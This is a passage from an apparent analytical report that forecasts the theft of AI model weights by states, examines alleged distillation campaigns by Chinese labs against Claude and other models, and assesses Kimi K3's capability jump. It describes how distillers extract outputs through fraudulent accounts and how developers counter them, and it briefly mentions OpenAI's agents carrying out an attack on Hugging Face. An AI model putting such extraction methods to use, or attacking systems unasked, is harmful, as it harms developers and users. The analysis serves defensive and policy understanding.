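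Dean also ran anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than their colleagues, but they also know the defences better than most forecasters.

Dean also assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with broad access to research secrets were leaking them to China at the start of the forecast, and that the share reaches 1% in 2026. With about 2,000 such employees in 2026, 1% would be 20 people. The starting figure is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. The leakers in Dean's forecast would have access to methods and not necessarily to weights, but they could help a hacker reach the weights too.

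### From a security level to a probability

A hazard rate converts judgements like these into a probability for any period. It is the probability per unit of time that a theft succeeds, if none has succeeded yet. Suppose the hazard rate h is constant, and divide a period t into many short steps. The chance of getting through a step of length Δt without a theft is about 1 − hΔt. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives e^(−ht), so the probability of at least one theft is

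P = 1 − e^(−ht)

If the chance of theft within a year is 20%, the hazard rate is 0.22 per year. At that rate, the chance is 11% over six months and 36% over two years. The two-year chance is less than 40% because some thefts in the second year would follow a successful theft in the first.

One way to choose h is to use Dean's definition, under which a laboratory that only just meets level 4 has a 5% chance of losing its weights to a standard state operation within two months. If the leading laboratories are below level 4, their chance is higher, so 5% per attempt is a low estimate. The annual probability then depends on how often a state tries.

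- With one two-month attempt in the year, it is 5%.
- With six attempts in a row against the same laboratory, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.31 per year.
- With six attempts against each of three laboratories, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%.

These figures treat each attempt as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a defence that stops a team in January will probably stop the same team in March. The number of serious attempts still matters as much as the quality of the defences, and outsiders know very little about that number. An analyst should also count every laboratory whose model would help the rival, because one successful theft from any of them is enough.

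### Why the rate changes

Hazard rates for theft are unlikely to stay constant for long. If the rate is h₁ for a period t₁, then h₂ for a period t₂, and so on, the formula becomes

P = 1 − e^(−(h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …))

Suppose a laboratory faces a hazard rate of 0.1 per year for nine months. It then finishes a much better model, and the rate rises to 0.6 for the three months it takes to strengthen its defences. The total hazard is 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.225, so the probability for the year is again 20%, but two-thirds of the hazard falls in the last three months. An analyst who spread the risk evenly over the year would underestimate it in those months, when a theft would help the rival most.

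A more valuable model raises the rate because it gives states a reason to move the operation from standard to top priority. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership saves its best attempt for a model worth the risk. Better defences lower the rate, but they take months or years to build, while a new model can become a target as soon as training ends.

AI helps both attackers and defenders. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who heads an association of leading AI developers, told a US congressional committee that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage of an attack, including extracting data. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, write fixes and sort through more security alerts than people could read. Meserole also argued that these abilities had improved steadily. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*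 (Barry, 2026) found that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. A forecaster can therefore adjust the hazard rate gradually as test results come in, without waiting for an incident.

It is unclear which side gains more overall. Access to the best models favours the American laboratories, which can use their models for defence before releasing them. But the defender has to find and close every route, because an attacker needs only one.

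AI can also make a theft harder to notice. Google found that Chinese hackers were installing AI on networks they had breached and that it helped them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). A year with no detected thefts would then be weaker evidence that none happened, even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

### What a quiet year is worth

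It is tempting to treat the lack of a confirmed theft as evidence that none has happened. It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the probability of a theft during the year, before taking the silence into account, and let d be the probability that someone would detect and disclose a theft by the end of the year. Then

probability of a theft, given silence = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

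Suppose p is 20% and d is 30%. In 1,000 years, thieves would succeed in 200, and 60 of those thefts would become public. That leaves 140 years with a hidden theft and 800 with no theft. All 940 look the same from outside, so the probability of a theft in a year when none becomes public is 140 ÷ 940, or about 15%, which is only five percentage points below p.

Suppose instead that d is 80%. Of the 200 thefts, 160 would become public and 40 would stay hidden. The probability of a theft in a quiet year is then 40 ÷ 840, or about 5%. Both analysts saw the same quiet year, but one's estimate is three times the other's because they hold different beliefs about detection. The table repeats the calculation for other illustrative inputs.

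| Chance that a theft becomes public (d) | Theft risk of 5% before the quiet year | Theft risk of 20% | Theft risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 47% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% | 41% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The absence of a disclosed theft is also weak evidence about the annual risk of theft. Suppose one expert puts that risk at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and an analyst considers them equally likely to be right. If 30% of thefts are disclosed, the probability of a year with no disclosed theft is 98.5% under the first expert's estimate and 85% under the second's. After such a year, the analyst should move from even odds to 54% for the first expert and 46% for the second.

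Several quiet years, meaning years with no disclosed theft, also do not rule out a hidden one. If each year has a 20% risk of theft and a theft has a 30% chance of being disclosed, the probability that at least one of three quiet years contains a hidden theft is 38%. With an 80% chance of disclosure, it is 14%. Older thefts may no longer matter, however. In the illustration with a rival that moves at 0.6 of the leader's speed, the advantage from a stolen model disappeared after about a year. The most recent year therefore deserves the most attention, though investigators have had the least time to discover a theft from that year.

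### Who would know, and why they might not tell

The chance that a theft is disclosed is the chance that someone detects it multiplied by the chance that someone then makes it public. A 30% chance of disclosure could combine a 60% chance of detection with a 50% chance that whoever knows about the theft reveals it. A government analyst who would hear about every detected theft can use the 60% figure, so a year with no detected thefts lowers the analyst's estimate of the chance that one occurred from 20% to 9%, compared with 15% using the 30% figure. Outsiders should use the 30% figure and give more weight to a credible official warning than to the absence of one.

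The victim of a theft may not know about it. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. A victim that does know may keep quiet because it worries about its customers and investors, or because it wants to watch the intruder for longer. After a break-in in 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. The public learned about it only from press reports in 2024.

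Companies can also be open about attacks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack before the public knew who was behind it, and that OpenAI admitted its models' role days later. Inferring a high disclosure rate from that case would be risky, because OpenAI's agents lacked an intelligence service's years of practice at hiding and Hugging Face had no national secret to protect.

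The victim's government might also find out by spying on the thief. In Dean's forecast, the American government learns of the theft within a month. But a public accusation could reveal how it knows, so officials may prefer to warn the company privately. The Cipher Brief piece recommends classified briefings for developers, and Meserole describes private channels through which six large companies already share information about threats. With such channels, dozens of people could know about a theft without the public learning of it. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew about. This suggests that for a top-priority state operation, a 30% chance of disclosure is more realistic than 80%, and even 30% may be too high.

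The thief certainly knows about the theft and has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Announcing it would prompt the victim to strengthen its defences and might bring sanctions or retaliation. Wider use of the stolen model makes it more likely that someone notices, so the thief can also keep the model away from its own country's companies, though it then gets less use out of it.

### How far apart reasonable estimates can be

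There is a strong case that theft is likely. The leading laboratories don't claim to be able to stop the best state hackers, and a frontier model could save a rival months of work. States have broken into better-protected places, including American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. They also reuse their tools, so another attempt costs them much less than an outsider would estimate from the price of the tools. RAND's experts assume that states have methods nobody else has seen, which an estimate based on known attacks would miss.

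Theft may be harder than this, mostly because of the nature of the weights. They take up terabytes and are stored in a few locations, so copying them is easier to notice and block than the theft of a document. Few employees need to copy the whole file, so a developer can make them work through software that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights. A laboratory can also fall short of SL3 by missing some of a long list of measures while still protecting the weights strongly. RAND replies that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, since an attacker can choose the easiest route.

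A state may also have decided against stealing weights so far, or may be waiting for a better model. Instead, it can download open-weight models legally, distil the best public models, or steal research methods. These alternatives become less attractive as the best unreleased models pull ahead of anything the state can get without stealing weights.

Most of the evidence for a high risk is about what a determined state could do, while many of the doubts are about whether any state has decided to do it. If both are right, the hazard rate would have been fairly low in past years and would rise sharply when a laboratory builds a model that states consider worth a top-priority operation. An annual figure based on those earlier years would then be too low for the period that matters most.

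The best evidence for narrowing the range would be about how much data can leave the data centres. If a laboratory's hardware strictly limits this, a thief needs longer to copy the weights and has more chances to be caught, so the limit reduces h and raises d. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Learning that a laboratory has these limits, and that outside testers have tried and failed to get a large file past them, is a better reason to lower the estimate than another year without news.

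## What distillation transfers and how quickly

A rival that can't steal a frontier model's weights can still train its own model on the answers the frontier model gives customers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones this way, but American companies object when a competitor does it without permission. The important unknown for an analyst is how many months of progress a rival gains from distillation.

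### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j ÷ T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a score of 6, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 3, they are 64%, 24% and 12%, which makes it much easier for a student model to learn that the teacher assigns Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne.

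Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google built the original distillation loss on this idea in 2015. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−log q(correct token)] + λ × T² × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. The part in square brackets is ordinary training on the correct answer, at a temperature of 1. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_i × log(p_i ÷ q_i) over all tokens, with both models at temperature T, and it is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. The developer chooses λ to balance ordinary training against matching the teacher. A higher temperature weakens the teacher's signal by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies by T² to compensate.

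This loss requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but a commercial API usually returns only text, or text with the probabilities of a few leading tokens. A student with only the text has to treat the teacher's reply as the correct answer and learn to predict it token by token:

loss = −Σ_t log q(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where y_t is the t-th token of the reply. With enough replies, the student moves towards the same probabilities, but slowly. In the example, the teacher would write "Sydney" about once in 21 replies and "Melbourne" about once in 157.

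Text is therefore the weaker signal in theory, but it can transfer more in practice. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of copying a Qwen3 model's mathematical reasoning. Training on the highest few scores recovered 12% of the target skill, the full set of scores recovered 56%, and generated text recovered 96%. The student trained on the full set closed 99% of the KL difference, so it matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly but still lacked much of the skill. This is probably because the scores covered only the prompts, while the generated text contained the teacher's whole solution. Hiding a model's probabilities protects it less than the formulas suggest.

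### Starting and grading reinforcement learning

A teacher model can do more than supply text to imitate. After pretraining a model on huge amounts of general text, developers fine-tune it on good solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers fine-tune on solutions first because reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never succeeds.

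A stronger model can supply those solutions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the gains build on each other. A student model that starts out better solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples, and its improved answers can be used in pretraining the next model.

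The teacher can also clean the training data, write new problems and grade the student's attempts. CNAS notes that anyone can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a program still has all its features after being rewritten in another programming language. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Grading matters because pure imitation works badly on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) applies a known result from robotics and game-playing to language models. A student that copies a teacher's transcripts trains mostly on situations the teacher reached. After the student makes a mistake, it faces unfamiliar situations and tends to make more mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers, it finishes a 100-step task 37%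 of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes.

A distiller can get around part of this problem by asking the teacher to respond to the student's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent conversations between their own models and users to Claude, then trained on Claude's replies. This would give a student the teacher's responses to situations the student had encountered. It also takes many more exchanges than copying a fixed set of solutions, because the student's mistakes change as it improves.

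### What hidden reasoning removes

The most useful text for training a student model is a reasoning model's step-by-step reasoning, so the main American developers return only a summary of it with the final answer.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much accuracy a student model loses without its teachers' working. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model from Meta with about three billion parameters, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The experiment tested the student on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (competition problems).

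| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning raised the student's score by about 50 percentage points on the school problems and by one to five points on the competition problems. Some of the gain on the school problems may be superficial, because a model that starts near zero on school mathematics probably has trouble setting out an answer at all. On the competition problems, the student was probably too small to follow the harder arguments, in which case hiding them would have made little difference to its score.

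Summaries of the reasoning helped the student less than the full text but generally more than answers alone. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces what a student can learn but doesn't prevent it from learning. Distillers also try to obtain the hidden text. Anthropic says it blocked the vast majority of one company's attempts but that some succeeded. Hiding the reasoning does even less against a rival that uses the teacher as a grader, because the grader's verdict is in the answer, which the rival can still see.

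### The alleged campaigns

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release.

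In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, which Ofonagoro (2026) rounds down to 28 million in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two counts may overlap, so an analyst shouldn't add them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September.

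An exchange can be a sentence or a long program, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much text was collected. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in the February figures contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column of the table applies this range to every campaign, though the real lengths surely differed.

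| Company | When Anthropic published the figure | Exchanges | Rough size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | over 23 million | 215 to 575 billion |
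| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. An equal split of the February total among the three companies would give each eight to 21 times as much, though CNAS argues that the difference is orders of magnitude. The actual split was unequal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's and Alibaba's campaigns were much larger than that dataset. But pretraining a frontier model takes many trillions of tokens, so most of these campaigns could have supplied only a small part of the data needed.

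The counts could be too low or too high. Each developer can count only the campaigns it detects on its own service. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the accounts that Alibaba used, so some of the traffic may belong to other companies. Anthropic says it made the attributions with high confidence, but they rest on account and network records that outsiders can't check.

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable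 5, a claim that remains in dispute.

The advisory names many teacher models but gives little evidence outsiders could check, and at least one detail looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 as a teacher for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of those models, but the list is still poor evidence of what went into the original R1.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had said that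 many American companies distilled Chinese models.

The ministry is right that distillation is normal, and Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5's outputs is an American example. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In the article, the ministry defends distillation in general and doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that distillation is widespread, though how much it helps is much less certain.

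### How much a student gains

In an early study from 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its knowledge, and that using a better base model helped more than training on more answers. Those models were weak by current standards and learned mostly from short chat replies, so the study is a poor guide to what a large model can learn from long worked solutions.

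In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained many student models and fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from the available computing power and how the developer divides it between teacher and student. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to an amount of computing power that rises with the student's size. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is better.

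A company that distils a competitor's model has an advantage because the competitor has already paid to train the teacher. The advantage disappears once the company has enough computing power, so distillation is most useful to companies that are short of chips. Busbridge and colleagues' exact break-even points don't apply to the alleged campaigns, because their student models learned from the teacher's probabilities, while the campaigns collected text.

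*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the compute needed for a distilled model with eight billion parameters at about 622 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), against an estimated 1.2 million to train a model of that size from scratch. The ratio is about 1,900 to one. Since 622 GPU-hours is far too little to train such a model from nothing, the distilled model almost certainly started from an existing base model. A rival that has to build its own base would still need most of the 1.2 million GPU-hours.

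A student model with a good enough base model can match a frontier model on a narrow task. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), the task was to predict which parts of a document hold readers' attention. Five frontier models scored 10,000 documents, and a student learned from their combined scores. An early student did clearly worse than the best single frontier model. Tripling the training data barely helped a simple version of the student. Switching to Qwen3-8B, which could read the whole document, raised agreement with the teachers from 0.71 to 0.88 and brought the student level with the best single frontier model. The student kept about 90% of the five teachers' advantage over a simple baseline.

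Ten thousand documents is far fewer than millions of exchanges, which suggests that narrow skills can transfer quickly. General ability is harder to copy and to measure. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also found that the gains spread to subjects that hardly appeared in the data, including biology and cyber skills. If that is right, an analyst can't assume that a campaign aimed at coding leaves a rival's cyber skills unchanged. Anthropic published no figures with these findings, and it has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is powerful.

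### Whether distillation is the core

NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, rather than a supplement. CNAS similarly argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into something that didn't help. That effort is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but it is a weak measure of how far behind they would be without it.

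Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, takes the opposite view in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*. Chan told a US congressional committee that distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent" and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to original work that American researchers recognise. For example, DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts, which Z.ai has adopted, and Moonshot has a different method for the same purpose. A company can't learn such designs only by collecting Claude's solutions to coding problems. But Chan gives no figure for the limit, and a company could develop efficient designs and still distill heavily in the later stages of training.

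According to CNAS, nobody has settled how much distillation helps because the direct test would require training a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders don't have the company's base model, its private training data or the distilled exchanges, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that the benefit probably varies with the target skill and with how well a company can fit the new data into its own training. There might therefore be no single figure for the effect of distillation, even if the data were public.

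A model's pattern of strengths doesn't settle the role of distillation either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce that pattern, since worked solutions in coding and science are easier to collect, but so would a decision to spend scarce chips on commercially useful skills, as CNAS acknowledges. GLM-5.2's results are similarly ambiguous. It lagged further on simulated networks than on short cyber tasks. A student that had mostly imitated its teacher would struggle with long tasks, but so might any model whose developer had less computing power for reinforcement learning.

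The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Distilled data could make up most of what a company uses for fine-tuning and still be fairly easy to replace with data from the company's own models, other open-weight models or paid experts. CNAS notes that China has relatively few companies that sell expert data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which suggests that replacing the data would take time. A forecaster needs to know how many months a company would lose by switching, and can't work that out from terms like "core" or "a limited extent".

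### Safeguards and the delay to GLM-5.5

American developers have begun to make distillation harder, which is a rough version of the missing experiment. Besides hiding reasoning, Anthropic looks for the repetitive, high-volume requests typical of distillation, checks some types of customer more closely and shares warning signs with other companies. It is also trying to make replies less useful as training data without harming ordinary customers. The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. This could hurt a distiller more than a ban, because one that didn't notice the changes would train on bad data, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers.

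In late November 2026, Reuters reported signs that the safeguards were working (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but didn't. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, about a month late. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too.

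The report counts against the view that distillation contributes nothing, since blocking it would then delay no one, but it is weak evidence of the size of the effect. The claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous source, who only partly blamed the safeguards. The model has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the one behind Z.ai's current products, and developers often miss deadlines on much larger models. Z.ai also kept improving in the meantime, releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. That release uses the existing smaller model and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

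New limits on chips make the delay harder to interpret. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The source expected this rule to push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the model arrives in March, the rule may account for part of the four-month delay, and lifting the safeguards might have saved less than four months.

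Access to chips appears to have a larger effect on Moonshot than any effect reported so far for distillation. The company rents computing power abroad, and people familiar with it expect the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. No comparable estimate exists for safeguards against distillation.

Constantin writes that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's newest models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A safeguard at one company therefore sets a rival back only by the difference between that company's model and the next-best one the rival can use. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on an American one, others can distil from the Chinese model. If its weights are open, they also get its full output probabilities.

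### Why distillation holds a gap down

Stealing a model's weights can immediately cut a rival's gap to the age of the stolen version, but a distiller can learn only from models it can query. Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it hasn't released to the general public. If the leader holds its models back for four months, a distiller starts at least four months behind the internal frontier, however good its methods are.

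Distillation also takes time, though collecting the data may be the quickest part. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million would take about five days to collect. The distiller then has to filter the data, train on it, usually run reinforcement learning, and test the result.

If all this takes three months and the student then equals the teacher, the rival is three months behind the public frontier on the day it releases the model. If it releases a model every six months, as Moonshot has tended to do, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. Several companies with staggered releases can keep their country's lag shorter than that.

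In reality, a student usually recovers only part of the difference. Let f be the share of the remaining gap that distillation closes with each release, F the number of points the frontier gains between releases, and E the number the rival gains through its own work. If these stay constant, the gap settles at

gap just after a release = (1 − f) × (F − E) ÷ f

The frontier has recently gained 14 ECI points a year, so F is 7 for a release every six months. If E is 4, the rival would fall 3 points further behind every half-year without distillation.

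| Share of the gap closed at each release (f) | Gap just after a release | Gap just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | grows by 3 points each time | grows by 3 points each time |
| 25% | 9 points (7.7 months) | 12 points (10.3 months) |
| 50% | 3 points (2.6 months) | 6 points (5.1 months) |
| 75% | 1 point (0.9 months) | 4 points (3.4 months) |

These inputs are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any f between zero and one when the frontier gains more than the rival gains through its own work. Distillation stops the gap from growing but never closes it. A rival that falls further behind has more to learn, so it gains more from its next round of distillation, as long as its base model is good enough to absorb it.

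The effect of safeguards also builds up gradually. If they cut f from 50% to 25%, the gap is 4.5 points instead of 3 after the next release, and 5.6 after the one after that. After a year the rival has lost a little over two months, and the gap is still moving towards its new level of 9 points. A short delay to one model, such as GLM-5.5, could therefore be the start of a larger effect, or it could be the whole effect if the rival finds another teacher.

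### When a student can pass its teacher

A student trained only to imitate its teacher can't reliably do better than the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the two give identical answers. Doing better requires another source of information, and the easiest is a way to check answers. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems on a single try. If the student's developer collects four independent answers to each problem, at least one will be correct for 97% of the problems. A student trained only on the correct answers may then solve more than 60% on a single try. The actual gain would be smaller than independence implies, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

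Once the student can solve some problems, reinforcement learning can improve it further by training it on its own attempts, as long as a program or another model can grade them. A teacher can be a useful grader even on tasks it can't do well, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. The rival is then limited by its own chips, its supply of problems and the quality of the grader.

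A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers. The attention-prediction student learned from five models that did better together than any one did alone. The student scored slightly higher than the best single model, but well within the margin of error.

These routes work best for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, and for narrow skills with plenty of good data. They help much less with long research projects, where a useful grade may take months. If a rival's model outperforms its presumed teacher on coding tests, distillation followed by reinforcement learning is enough to explain the result. If it also does better on long, open-ended tasks, the rival probably has strong methods of its own or access to something better than the public model.

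## Judging the source of a sudden jump: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Six days later, the White House's science adviser accused the company of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 is a good case for practising attribution because its scores, design and weights are public, and people have cited almost every kind of evidence about where its abilities came from.

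Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, up from 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was then 87 days old. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gave the older model a score of 54 in April, but on an earlier version of the index. An analyst could easily compare that 54 with K3's 57 and see a gain of only three points instead of 13.

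About a week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. K3 made both forecasts less credible but didn't refute them, since it scored below Fable 5 on every broad index. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also compared K3 with a May estimate from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that China was six to 12 months behind. Amodei was describing only the most dangerous cyber capabilities, where K3 turned out to be much weaker than in coding.

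### How much of the jump was unexpected

Before looking for the cause of a jump, an analyst should check how much of it the rival's own trend predicted. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the scores of Moonshot's models rose from 140.6 ECI points in July 2025 (Kimi K2) to 151.0 in April 2026 (K2.6), a rate of 13.5 points a year. Extending that trend to K3's release date gives 154.2. K3 scored 157.3, with a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7.

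The unexpected part is therefore about three points, or a little under three months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. If the line starts from K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the unexpected part is nearly four points.

K3's size could account for much of this. It has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6, and Moonshot says design changes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks K3 may be roughly what one should have expected from a Kimi model of that size, and that Moonshot won't be able to repeat such an increase soon. A preliminary ECI score put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed 17 days later with 156.4 points, so K3 was more surprising as a Moonshot model than as a Chinese one.

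### Weeks or months behind

Epoch's September data puts Fable 5 at 162.5 points, 5.15 more than K3. At 14 points a year, the gap is

12 × 5.15 ÷ 14 = 4.4 months

Release dates give the same estimate. The first model to score above K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, 4.4 months before K3. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch's fitted line had reached 163.4 by mid-July, which would put K3 5.2 months behind. The scores are also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% range for the difference would be about one to nine points, or one to eight months. The two models share many benchmarks, so the real range is probably narrower.

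Published estimates vary just as widely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz put the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated it in several ways, using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3.

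| Source | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | weeks | overall standing |
| scaling01 | 1.5 months | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models |
| scaling01 | 2.9 months | Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends |
| Epoch AI's September scores | 4.4 months | ECI, best estimates |
| Mowshowitz | 6 months (at least 4) | judgement, including practical use |
| scaling01 | 6.1 months | ECI, fitted trends |
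| Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz | about 8 months | quality of pretraining |
| scaling01 | 8.6 months | Moonshot's projected delay in reaching the level of Mythos Preview |

The last row is based on when Moonshot will reach a level the leader has already reached, while most of the others are based on when the leader was at K3's level. The Artificial Analysis figures are low partly because K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of that index by scaling01's count.

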